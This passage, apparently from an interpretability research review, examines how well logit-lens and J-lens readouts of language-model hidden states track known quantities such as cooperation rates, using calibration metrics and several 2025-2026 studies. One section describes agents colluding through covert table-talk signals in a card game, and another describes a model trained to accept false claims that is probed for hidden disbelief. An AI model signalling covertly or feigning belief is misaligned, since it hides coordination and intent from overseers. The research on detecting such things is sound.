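| | Cleo | Ben | Ana | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cooperation rate | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Readout | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Size of the error | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.320 | 0.273 | 0.170 | 0.254 |
| Best possible Brier score | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.190 |

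The readouts rank the players correctly and rise in equal steps, as the true rates do, so the correlation is 1. But they differ from the true rates by 0.22 on average, and they make Cleo look like someone who usually cooperates.

For a readout $q$ and a true rate $p$, the expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. No readout can reduce the second term, which comes from chance in the player's moves. A projection that gave all three players 0.50 would carry no information about them, but it would average 0.250, slightly better than the 0.254 in the table for a projection that ranks them perfectly.

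*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recounts a standard decomposition of the Brier score that explains this result. The first term measures miscalibration (0.064 here), the second measures how well the readouts separate players who actually differ (0.060), and the third depends only on the overall rate of cooperation (0.250). The score is $0.064 - 0.060 + 0.250 = 0.254$, so miscalibration worsens it slightly more than separation improves it.

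The calibration slope measures how much the true rate rises per unit increase in the readout. Here the true rate rises by 0.6 while the readout rises by 0.1, so the slope is 6, compared with 1 for a calibrated readout. Statisticians more often calculate the slope on log-odds, which gives about 6.3. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close together, and a slope below 1 means they are too far apart. The slope needs to be reported with an average error, because scores that were all 0.1 too high would also have a slope of 1.

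Many studies report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. The result depends on how the bins are chosen. If all three players fall into one bin, the gap is only 0.15, because Ana's score is too low and the others are too high, so the errors partly cancel. A projection that gave everyone 0.50 would have an ECE of zero in this example without showing which players are more likely to cooperate, so ECE should be reported with a measure of ranking.

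Methods that rank forecasts about equally well can also differ in calibration on real data. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probabilities with those a trained probe estimated from its hidden states. The two ranked 3,020 forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.758 and 0.756, but the stated probabilities had about twice the calibration error, 0.093 against 0.044.

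### There is no direct test on several named agents

No published study appears to have given several named agents different known frequencies and then scored a logit-lens or J-lens readout for each, so we have no correlation or calibration figure for the kind of score in the Ana, Ben and Cleo example. Das and Dube knew their opponents' strategies, but they scored answers about strategy labels and used one unnamed opponent at a time.

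The closest test of a lens against a known quantity uses a hidden card count. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, studied a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model playing every agent in a card game. One player used innocent-sounding table talk to signal to a partner whether the count was negative, neutral or "hot", and the partner bet accordingly. The researchers applied the J-lens to the partner's hidden states at the end of the signaller's message and checked whether the top ten tokens at any of 20 layers included words characteristic of each range.

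Words for the true range appeared in 41% of negative hands, 54% of neutral hands and 62% of hot hands, more often than words for either of the other ranges. When the same player had honest instructions and read the same message, words for any given range appeared in at most 10% of hands. The lens therefore detected a quantity that the message did not state openly. But the characteristic words for each range came from readouts on hands of that range, which makes the test easier than using words chosen in advance. The test also checked only which of three ranges was present, and the quantity described the cards, not how often a player does something.

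Both *Silent Alarm* (2026) and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) warn against reading the J-lens's distribution as a next-token prediction, so we have no reason to expect a share of 0.80 for "cooperate" to mean that Ana cooperates 80% of the time. To convert scores to rates, a researcher would have to fit the conversion on some players and test it on others.

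Such a test needs many more than three players. A meaningless readout would put three players in the right order one time in six by chance, and a straight line fitted to only three players can match the data closely even when the readout is wrong.

### How well calibrated is the logit lens?

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) measured the logit lens's calibration layer by layer in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, although their subject was news articles. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether articles were real or fake. The models answered A or B, and the researchers varied which letter meant "real" so that a preference for one letter would not distort the results. They read the top token and its probability at every layer, then compared that confidence with accuracy over three sets of labelled articles.

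In the 32-layer models, the answer did not emerge until around layer 22. Confidence then briefly exceeded accuracy, but fell again in the last layers. At the final layer, where a logit lens gives the model's ordinary output, the ECE ranged from 0.016 to 0.289, depending on the model and the articles. The best value came from a Llama model that judged 87% of one set correctly, and the worst from a Qwen model that judged 62% of a harder set correctly.

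A score for Ana from the upper-middle layers could therefore be too extreme even if the model's final output were well calibrated. But in tests on multilingual questions, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that using intermediate layers could improve calibration. Drawing on selected layers and fitting a rising curve from scores to known outcomes reduced the ECE of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 23.5% to 2.8%. The best layers seem to depend on the task, so it would be unsafe to reuse a layer range from news articles on game logs.

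Writing style also affected calibration. Singh and colleagues used versions of the articles with fake stories rewritten in the style of reputable newspapers and real ones in the style of tabloids. Accuracy, averaged over four sets of rewrites, fell to 56% to 69% of its original value, while confidence stayed high. The ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35 in every combination of model and dataset. In a separate comparison, sensational or emotional rewrites raised it by 0.22 to 0.40, while sober rewrites changed it by −0.03 to 0.10.

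The researchers caution that the sensational rewrites might impair the models on any task, not just judging truth, and that one older model wrote all the rewrites used to compare styles. Still, the result is a reason to test a belief score on more than one kind of log. A score that works on a table of moves could fail on a gossipy account of the same moves, even though the cooperation rate is the same in both.

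Adjusting the scores afterwards can repair some errors. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by the same positive number. It would not fix the example with Cleo at 0.60, because her logit difference stays positive after division, which keeps her probability above 50%. The correction also requires adding a constant to the logit difference, and the researcher can only find the right constant by using players whose rates are known.

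### Checking readouts against data on real firms and places

Readouts can also be tested on real firms and people instead of invented players, because counts of many facts about them already exist. No published study appears to have used a logit lens or J-lens to estimate how often a real person, firm or AI model does something and then checked the estimate against such counts. Studies that used trained regressions have come closer to this test.

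In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) gave models unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They took the hidden state at the last token and trained a linear regression to predict the official figure. Their largest datasets covered 3,142 US counties and 1,986 listed US firms, with variables such as unemployment, total assets and return on equity. For the county data, they tested the regression only on counties in US states left out of training.

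The regression usually did better than the model's written answers on less common statistics, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For familiar statistics such as population, the written answers were as good or better. On many variables, the model wrote the same few numbers for many counties, while the regression's estimates varied more smoothly. Across the county and firm data, the regression's rank correlation was on average 16 percentage points higher than that of the written answers for both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

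For most firm variables, the regression worked as well when the prompt contained only the firm's name as when it also mentioned the statistic. This suggests that a model's hidden state at a firm's name may already contain information about the firm before the prompt asks for it. However, the researchers relied mainly on Spearman correlation, which, like AUC, depends only on the order of the estimates, so the result isn't evidence that the estimates were calibrated.

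A high correlation can also come from knowing what group something belongs to. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) re-examined earlier work that used regressions on hidden states to recover the locations of places and facts about historical figures. Within continents, a Llama-2 model's predictions of latitude correlated at 0.80 with the true values, while giving each place the average latitude of its country reached 0.92. Fixed vectors learned without a transformer, from the words that appear near names in text, closed most of the gap between simple word vectors and the language models.

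For a readout about firms, the equivalent check would be to guess each firm's industry average. A score for how often a construction company misses its deadlines is little evidence about that company if any other builder would get the same score. Invented players avoid part of this problem because their names have no record in the training data, although a name can still carry associations.

### Trained regressions can recover exact posteriors

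When researchers design the process that generates the text, they can calculate the ideal-observer posterior exactly. The studies below all use trained regressions to read this posterior from hidden states. Training a regression includes fitting a scale and shift, which an untrained projection lacks. For example, a regression could map readouts of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 exactly onto posteriors of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. These studies can therefore show that a model's hidden states contain the posterior, but not that a vocabulary projection would give the right probabilities.

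The posterior they test also contains more information than a cooperation rate. Suppose one reader is sure that Ben chooses each move by tossing a fair coin. Another thinks Ben is equally likely to be someone who always cooperates or someone who always defects. Both give a 50% chance that he will cooperate next. If he does, the first reader stays at 50% and the second goes to 100%. Before the move, a score based on "cooperate" and "defect" is the same for both readers, although they hold different beliefs about Ben.

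Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether ordinary language models track beliefs of this richer kind. They generated sequences of the letters F, Q and V from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random among hidden states and emits a letter at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. The ideal observer updates a probability for each of these states after every letter. They gave the sequences to six open language models without explaining where the letters came from, then trained regressions to recover the ideal observer's probabilities from the language models' own hidden states.

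At the best layer for each combination of model and process, the regressions explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the probabilities on held-out positions ($R^2$). They explained almost none when the researchers shuffled the probabilities among positions or replaced them with random ones. Overwriting the relevant part of the hidden state with an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting the appropriate belief left them about as good as before. This is strong evidence that the models used a representation resembling the posterior.

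The researchers tested the readouts under favourable conditions. They selected 40 processes that the models could predict almost optimally. They read the hidden states only after 15,000 letters, because the predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle. They also tested each regression on the same sequence they had fitted it to. Regressions applied to the earliest parts of the sequences did worse. Ana's log might have only 40 rounds, though a cooperation rate is much easier to infer than a process with several hidden states.

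The study includes one result from a vocabulary projection. Balcells and colleagues trained tuned lenses to match the true probabilities of the next letter, instead of the model's own output as is usual. In most cases, the lenses' predictions were closer to the truth than the model's final output, so the hidden states contained useful information that the output did not fully reflect. But because these lenses were trained on the true probabilities, they are closer to probes than to the tuned lens described earlier, and their success is not evidence that an ordinary lens is calibrated.

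*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used more natural language. A model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight directions at each token. The active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same at each token and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the documents and used a regression to estimate which direction had been active at each token.

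At its best layer, the regression had an $R^2$ of 0.49 against the ideal observer's probabilities. The direction it rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The ideal observer was correct only 76.2% of the time because the text often gave too little evidence, so 24 percentage points of the regression's error rate of about 42% were unavoidable.

Control models make the result less impressive. Another transformer learned from documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, so it had no ring to learn. On the original documents, a regression on its hidden states still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. A model could therefore get most of the original score by recognising the eight directions without learning the order in which they change. The regression identified the direction better than chance even with a model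 trained on ordinary text, although its $R^2$ was low. A study of Ana could use a similar control by reading a model that had not seen her log entries in order.

### Separate beliefs about interacting agents

Ana, Ben and Cleo influence each other, so a model has to track its expectations about each of them separately. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied this in small transformers trained on sequences that two artificial agents produced together. Each agent had its own hidden states and responded to the other's latest action. The researchers proved that if an ideal observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent after every observed action, even though the agents react to each other.

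This lets a model store the beliefs much more compactly. Suppose there are two agents with three hidden states each, and one agent also has three possible actions. By the paper's formulas, a joint belief over all the combinations needs $3 \times 3 \times 3 - 1 = 26$ dimensions, while separate beliefs need $3 + 3 \times 3 - 2 = 10$. The difference grows quickly with more agents.

The transformers learned the separate version. After 50,000 training steps, linear regressions on the last layer recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, the model's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those of an ideal observer with the new belief. This did not work for every process they tried.

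It is the clearest evidence that a transformer can hold accurate beliefs about several agents at once and keep them in separate parts of its hidden states. It does not yet show what happens in a language model that reads about Ana. The transformers only predicted these particular agents, which had no names and were distinguished by their place in the sequence. The separation also broke down when the researchers merged some of the agents' actions into coarser categories. A log that recorded only "someone defected in round 6" might cause a similar problem, because evidence that Ana defected would also be evidence that Ben and Cleo had not.

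### Do models update by the right amount?

Even a perfect projection would give poor estimates of Ana's rate if the model's estimate from her log were wrong. Two studies compare models' answers with an exact Bayesian benchmark, but neither reads intermediate hidden states.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) used the same formula as the example of Ana's log. It showed seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters a series of 100 coin flips, one at a time, and asked them to predict the next flip after each one. The coins had a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and the larger models distinguished the three coins more clearly. But the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger models' predictions frequently moved much closer to 0% or 100% than the evidence justified.

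If this pattern held for Ana's log, the ranking would be good but the rates would be too moderate or too extreme, depending on the model. A projection that accurately read a large model's exaggerated expectation would still give a score that is wrong by every standard above. Comparing the projection with the model's own prediction of Ana's next move would help separate errors in the projection from errors in the model's expectation.

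Samanta and colleagues also had models read film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types. Larger models were better at inferring the type but did not reliably use it to predict the user's next rating accurately. Similarly, a model could recognise Ana as a cooperative player but poorly estimate how often she will cooperate.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, looked at how models respond to the stated reliability of a source. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a source that was supposedly right with probability $r$. When wrong, the source chose at random among the three incorrect options. If the hinted answer is correct, the source names it with probability $r$. If another answer is correct, the source names the hinted one with probability $(1-r)/3$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives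 the factor by which a Bayesian reader multiplies the odds of the hinted answer, so its log-odds should change by

$$\ln\left(\frac{3r}{1-r}\right)$$

A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and the formula gives zero. If the source is right less often than that, its hint is evidence against the answer it names, so the log-odds should fall.

Raising the stated reliability from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89. The increase was 1.46 in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, about a quarter of what it should have been, and 0.40 in a small Gemma model, about 7%. On average, hints also made the named answer more likely when the source was described as no better than chance, and even when it was described as never right.

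Guo and colleagues estimated these shifts from the final answers in hundreds of separate runs per question, so they measured how the models responded to a hint. A model might represent a source's 5% reliability correctly and follow the hint anyway. In a small synthetic experiment, the researchers rewarded a transformer equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, although it followed the informative one more. If training has had a similar effect on language models, their tendency to follow a source will be a poor measure of their beliefs about its reliability.

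## What can a readout invent, and what can it miss?

Calibration tests can show that Ana's score is wrong, but not where it came from. The word "cooperate" can rank high at her name for reasons unrelated to her moves. A model can also track her moves without that word ranking high anywhere near her name.

### Common words that score high everywhere

The last step of a projection can favour some tokens whatever the hidden state contains. GPT-2's final normalisation rescales a vector and then adds a fixed vector to it. The unembedding matrix turns that fixed vector into a constant head start $c_v$ for each token:

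$$z_v = \langle w_v, \tilde h\rangle + c_v$$

Here $w_v$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix and $\tilde h$ is the rescaled hidden state. An amateur researcher who tried to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 found a correlation of 0.656 between these head starts and the log of each token's frequency in a sample of 300,000 tokens, so common tokens tend to start ahead of rare ones.

If "cooperate" has a baseline logit 0.7 higher than "defect", this doesn't affect comparisons between players, but a player about whom the model has no expectation scores 0.67 instead of 0.50.

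Qwen and Llama models use a normalisation that adds no fixed vector, but a token's frequency may still affect its score through the length of its row, $w_v$. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* raises the possibility that English words have slightly longer rows than words in other languages because they are more common. A longer row makes a token's positive scores higher and its negative scores lower, but a top-ten list shows only the highest scores.

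The replication failed. It used 60 prompts to test how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next. On GPT-2 Small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 Medium, it did better at 22 of 23 layers, and the two lenses were one rank apart at the remaining layer. This test favors the logit lens, but the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead. Removing the head starts changed the ranks a lot but didn't change which lens did better.

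The J-lens did better against the logit lens when the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix, winning at 7 of 11 layers. But this version gave only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Because commas are common in ordinary text, a lens that nearly always outputs them can get a respectable average rank while carrying almost no information about the prompt.

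This is weak evidence against the J-lens in general, because the models were tiny, the lens was built from at most 150 texts, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The code did pass two sensible checks. In one, the J-lens became identical to the logit lens when its matrix was the identity. Before reading Ana's score, researchers should therefore test the lens on the model they are studying and count how many different top tokens it gives on unrelated prompts.

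### Words from the texts behind the lens

The sample texts used to compute a J-lens can also add words to the readout. If the texts are game logs, a hidden state at a name often affects whether "cooperate" or "defect" appears a few words later. The average derivative includes that effect, so the lens may produce game words at any name, even one in a recipe. It is safer to compute the lens from unrelated text and to check that a second unrelated sample gives similar scores.

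Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem inside the model. According to the review, narrow fine-tuning may sometimes make a model represent its training domain constantly. A model fine-tuned on the Prisoner's Dilemma might then have "defect" in its readouts no matter which agent it is reading about. Changing the sample texts would fix the previous problem but not this one. Applying the lens to unrelated text, such as a few recipes, would reveal it, because "defect" would appear there too.

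### What a name brings with it

A model may associate a famous name with facts about that person, as in the Michael Jordan example. If the players in a log included a well-known philanthropist and a well-known fraudster, the readout could therefore give them very different scores for "cooperate" in the first round.

Ordinary names carry weaker cues. "Ana" suggests a woman who probably speaks Spanish or Portuguese, and the model may have learned stereotypes about how such people behave. No published study appears to have measured how much a name's gender or nationality changes a logit-lens or J-lens score for a trait.

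The name-only baseline gives a rough estimate, and the nine prompts that pair every name with every history give a better one. Suppose they produce these logit differences between "cooperate" and "defect":

| Name | 80% log | 50% log | 20% log | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The original game contains only the diagonal of the table, where Ana scores 1.5, Ben 0.5 and Cleo −0.3. The full table shows that 1.2 of the 1.8 gap between Ana and Cleo comes from their logs and 0.6 from their names. If the logs had no effect, the three players would still be in the correct order, with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and a researcher who tested only the original pairing would count that as a success.

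In this table, changing the log has the same effect for every name. If a poor record lowered Cleo's score more than Ana's, the model might be interpreting the same evidence differently depending on the name. Someone who wants to know what the model learned from the log should remove any name effect, but someone checking a hiring model for prejudice should keep it, because they are looking for expectations based on a candidate's name.

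### Words copied from the log

If "cooperate" has followed Ana's name 32 times in 40 rounds, a model may predict it again by copying what usually comes after "Ana". This can work, because copying in proportion to her past moves would give roughly the right rate. But the model can also copy "cooperate" from sentences that don't report her cooperating, such as "Ben begged Ana to cooperate" or "Ana refused to cooperate".

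One control is to shuffle the moves among the players. Over 40 rounds, Ana, Ben and Cleo cooperate 32, 20 and 8 times, so the log contains 60 cooperative moves and 60 defections. Shuffling them keeps the same words in the log but gives each player an expected cooperation rate of 50%. If Ana's average score over many shuffles is still 0.80, the score does not come from her record.

Shuffling Ana's own moves tests whether the score depends on their order. Her rate stays the same, so an observer who assumes she plays at a fixed rate should not change their estimate. A score that falls whenever the defections come last gives extra weight to recent moves. This could be reasonable if Ana might have changed her strategy, but the score would no longer measure her overall rate.

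The third control removes the words for the moves. The log can record them as "X" and "O" and explain once, at the start, which one helps the other player. If "cooperate" still scores higher at Ana's name than at Cleo's, the model must have connected the symbols with the trait. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may expect to write "X" instead of "cooperate".

### Words that the sentence is about to need

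The wording of a sentence can make particular words likely to come next, whatever the facts. After "the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia is", the natural next word is a judgement such as "true" or "false". A lens that picks up likely upcoming words will show both, even if the model has no doubt about the claim.

Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026), in *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, first mistook this effect for a discovery, then found the mistake by running controls. They applied a J-lens to Qwen3.5-4B near the end of each prompt and added up the probabilities of the words in each of three lists: support ("true", "correct"), refutation ("false", "myth") and hedging ("maybe", "depends"). They left out "yes", "no" and "not", which had scored high in every condition of a pilot.

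In 20 prompts, an authoritative source asserted a true fact and a weaker source denied it. Another 20 had a user state a common myth as a personal belief and ask about it. The control prompts asked for simple facts, such as a country's currency. The results seemed to show three things:

- Conflicting evidence greatly increased the probability of refutation words. At layer 24, it was about 13,000 times as high as in the control prompts.
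- The refutation words then faded towards the output, as if the model were suppressing a verdict.
- False beliefs produced a lot of hedging at every layer.

The second experiment changed the facts in the prompts but not the wording. When the weaker source agreed with the authoritative one, refutation words were still about 250 to 3,000 times as probable as in the control prompts, so most of the first effect came from the wording. True beliefs produced as much hedging as false ones. When the researchers let the model continue the conflict prompts, its output contained an explicit verdict in 17 of 20 cases, so it was not suppressing one.

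The balance between the lists, $B = \log_{10} F - \log_{10} T$, still distinguished denial from agreement, where $F$ and $T$ are the total probabilities of the refutation and support words. Sentence structure raises both totals, so much of its effect cancels. At layer 24, $B$ averaged +1.42 when the weaker source denied the fact and −1.63 when it agreed. These values correspond to refutation words having about 96% and 2% of the two lists' combined probability. $B$ was positive for 18 of 20 conflict prompts and negative for 17 of 20 agreement prompts.

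The paper attributes this result to neutrosophic logic, which gives truth, falsity and indeterminacy independent degrees. But $B$ is just the logit difference between two groups of words, as in Ana's score, divided by $\ln 10$. Leyva-Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that forcing the components to add up to one would not change $B$, although they argue that keeping them separate let them notice the effect of the wording. The result gives Ana another reason to use the difference between "cooperate" and "defect" instead of either word's score alone.

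Even the balance may not measure how the model weighs the evidence as a whole. The claims in the conflict prompts were true and the better source supported them, but the model often went on to call them false because the last source had denied them. So the lens was probably reading the verdict the model was about to give. The paired prompts also differed in whether a source confirmed or denied the claim, so the balance could partly reflect that wording. In Ana's case, a closing remark such as "Ben says Ana is unreliable" might affect her score more than 40 rounds of play would.

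A smaller result avoids the problem of the last source. When users stated their own beliefs, myths moved the balance towards refutation by a factor of about 4 to 10 compared with true beliefs. The sentences were otherwise the same and nobody contradicted the user, so the difference presumably came from factual information encoded in the model. Both results come from one small model and a few sentence patterns, and the study did not compare the J-lens with the logit lens or with the model's ordinary output.

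### A pointer in place of a word

A readout can also miss information that the model demonstrably uses. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about characters' beliefs. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Carla believes is in the cup.

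Prakash and colleagues found that the model solves this with internal references that work like pointers in a computer program:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering identifier, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the identifiers for Carla and the cup beside the one for the coffee. This binds the three together.
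3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their identifiers to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the matching identifiers at "coffee" and brings back the identifier for "second drink".
4. The model then uses that identifier to look back at "coffee" again and fetch the word itself.

The evidence comes from transplanting hidden states between stories. Suppose the right answer is "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second, where the characters and containers appear in the opposite order. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the second story into the first. When they copied it after layer 56 of 80, the model answered "tea", so the hidden state contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. The transplanted state must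 have contained a reference to a position in the story, which the model looked up in the first story instead of the second. The effect appeared in nearly all of the 80 pairs tested.

Prakash and colleagues did not apply a vocabulary projection, but we can work out why one might show nothing in those layers. The identifier for "second drink" is the same whether the drink is coffee or tea, so the unembedding matrix has no reason to map it to either. The J-lens should miss it too. Let $p$ be the strength of the reference to the second item. In a given text, increasing $p$ raises the score of whichever word is in second place, say by $a$ per unit, and to a first approximation leaves other words alone. Averaged over the sample texts, the effect on a word $v$ is

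$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial p}\right] \approx a \cdot P(\text{the second item is } v)$$

Almost no ordinary text has "coffee" or "defect" in that place, so the average is close to zero. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, and a pointer always refers to something specific to its text.

A projection can also miss a trait if it is taken at the wrong word. The binding was at the word for the drink, not at the character's name. If the model treats game logs in the same way, it may record Ana's moves at the words for those moves, and her name may carry little more than "first player". A projection at "The next player is Ana" could then show no sign of a trait. The word "cooperate" might appear only after "Ana will choose to", and only in late layers.

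Ana's log is also harder than these stories, because no single token contains her cooperation rate. The model has to combine 40 moves, and it may not do so until the text calls for a prediction. If it waits, a lens that found no expectation about Ana before that point would be correct, but the model might still be able to predict her next move.

Beliefs that the model attributes to Ana may be even harder to read. When told in a story that one character could see another's actions, the model used a further lookback to update what the observer knew. Prakash and colleagues found the layers involved but could not establish what information the model fetched. They suspect that it identifies the observed character, and there may be no single word for it.

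The review gives another reason a lens can miss a trait, even when the vocabulary has a word for it. A concept that many parts of a model use should have one consistent direction, which a lens can find. But if one component computes Ana's record and only one other component reads it, the two can use a private direction unrelated to the word "cooperate".

### When "false" fails to appear

Researchers sometimes treat the absence of a concept from a readout as evidence. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand claims, most of them false. Each document followed a tag stating its claim and treated the claim as true. The trained model often acted as if new false claims in the tag were true, but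 it could have done so without believing them.

They therefore looked for signs of disbelief with a J-lens. At each position, they counted how many of the top ten tokens came from a list of English and Chinese words for falsity, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, just after the model had read the fact. The researchers had trained each single-fact model on documents about one false fact, without a tag.

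| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Single-fact | the false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Single-fact | another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | new false fact | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | new true fact | 0.010 |

Sutradhar and Roger take the tag-trained model's low count as a sign that it does not internally treat the facts as false. The original model's high count shows that the lens can detect disbelief in at least one version of this model. Fine-tuning might have moved the representation of falsity to a direction the original lens could not read, so Sutradhar and Roger also fitted a new lens to each trained model. With these lenses, the difference between false and true facts was still no more than 0.004.

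We can also test the inference with their own data. They told each model twice that it was wrong and checked whether it still asserted the false fact. The tag-trained model, which had fewer falsity words in its readout, did so in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. But the tag-trained model dropped the fact in more than half of the conversations, although its readout showed almost no disbelief. Giving in to pressure doesn't prove that the model had disbelieved the fact all along, but it suggests that a lack of falsity words in the readout is not enough to establish a firm belief.

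The counts also did not predict which facts the tag-trained model would hold on to. The rank correlation between a fact's count and how often the model held it was +0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to +0.26. Nearly all the counts were close to zero, so there was little variation to correlate. The correlation was stronger, at −0.37, for a version of the model with further training. That training rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, which makes its behaviour less reliable evidence of belief.

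Another comparison suggests that the absence of falsity words is less specific to belief. The researchers put false statements from an older dataset in the system prompt without the tag. The original model averaged 1.74 falsity words and the trained models only 0.31 to 0.34, so training removed about four fifths of the signal even without the tag. The models may have become more likely to believe their system prompts in general, or less likely to represent falsity in a form that the J-lens can read. Fitting a new lens helps only if the information is still in a form that a J-lens can read.

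The word list also limits the conclusion. A model that was playing along might represent the fact as "fictional", "assumed" or "given" instead of "false", and none of these would count. Some of the study's false facts also describe events after the model's training data ended. The model would have no particular reason to think these were false, so we would expect no words from the list to appear for them, with or without the tag.

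How much silence should change our minds depends on how often the lens detects the state when it is present. Let $s$ be that detection rate and $f$ the rate of false alarms when it is absent. After a silent readout, the odds that the state is present are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

Suppose we want to know whether the model expects Ana to defect, and we start by giving this a probability of 50%. We test the lens on other players for whom the model's own predictions make its expectations clear. Suppose "defect" reaches the top ten for 18 of 20 players the model expects to defect, and for 1 of 20 others. If "defect" is then missing from the top ten at Ana's name, the probability that the model expects her to defect falls to about 10%. If the word had reached the top ten for only 6 of the 20 expected defectors, its absence at Ana's name would lower the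 probability only to 42%.

Sutradhar and Roger could estimate the detection rate in the original model, which recognised many of the facts as false. They could not measure it directly in the tag-trained model, because they did not know which facts, if any, that model secretly rejected. Donnelly and colleagues had the kind of label that Sutradhar and Roger lacked, because they could use the section sign. On the agent tasks, their best J-lens readout was close to chance, so its failure to detect something would have been almost no evidence that it was absent.

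Testing on known cases is easier with Ana, because the experimenter can add players with extreme records to the same log, such as Dan, who defects in every round. If the lens finds nothing at Dan's name either, we learn little from its finding nothing at Ana's. If it finds "defect" at Dan's name, that is encouraging, but it may still miss a player who defects 60% of the time.

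## Do trained probes or direct questions work better?

If a lens shows nothing at Ana's name, a researcher can still train a probe on the same hidden state or ask the model about her. The two methods have different requirements and can fail in different ways.

| Method | What it needs | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | hidden states, and many examples labelled with the right answer | it may read a property that merely accompanies the label, or one the model does not use |
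| Direct question | permission to send prompts | the question changes the context, and the answer may be polite, strategic or worked out on the spot |
| Vocabulary projection | hidden states, the unembedding matrix and a choice of words | it misses traits that have no suitable word, and some words score high for other reasons |

The main drawback of a probe is that it needs labels. To train one for cooperation rates, a researcher would write logs for many invented players and use their known rates as labels. In the model that Das and Dube studied, a linear probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers, one for each entry in the hidden state plus a constant. It can therefore exactly match almost any set of rates for up to 5,121 players, even random ones, so the probe has to be tested on players that weren't in its training data.

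Even if a probe works on new players, the model may not use the information the probe detects. That information might be only a count of how often "cooperate" follows Ana's name.

With a direct question, by contrast, researchers can ask for a percentage, or for a trait such as "cooperates only after being cooperated with", which no single token expresses. But a model trained to be agreeable may describe Cleo too favorably, and a model that expects Ana to read its answer may have a reason to mislead her.

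### Probing for what a character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) provided early evidence that a probe can separate a character's belief from the facts. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each version ends with a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four combinations.

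| Story | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | true, and Noor believes it | false, and Noor does not believe it |
| Noor misses the swap | true, but Noor does not believe it | false, but Noor believes it |

The researchers gave these texts to Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. (A head is one of the parallel units that move information between tokens.) For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether the character believed it.

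The second task is hard to pass by accident. Knowing only which statement appears, or only whether Noor saw the swap, gives the right answer half the time. A linear probe can add features but cannot make the effect of one depend on the other, so it can succeed only if the head's output already combines the two facts.

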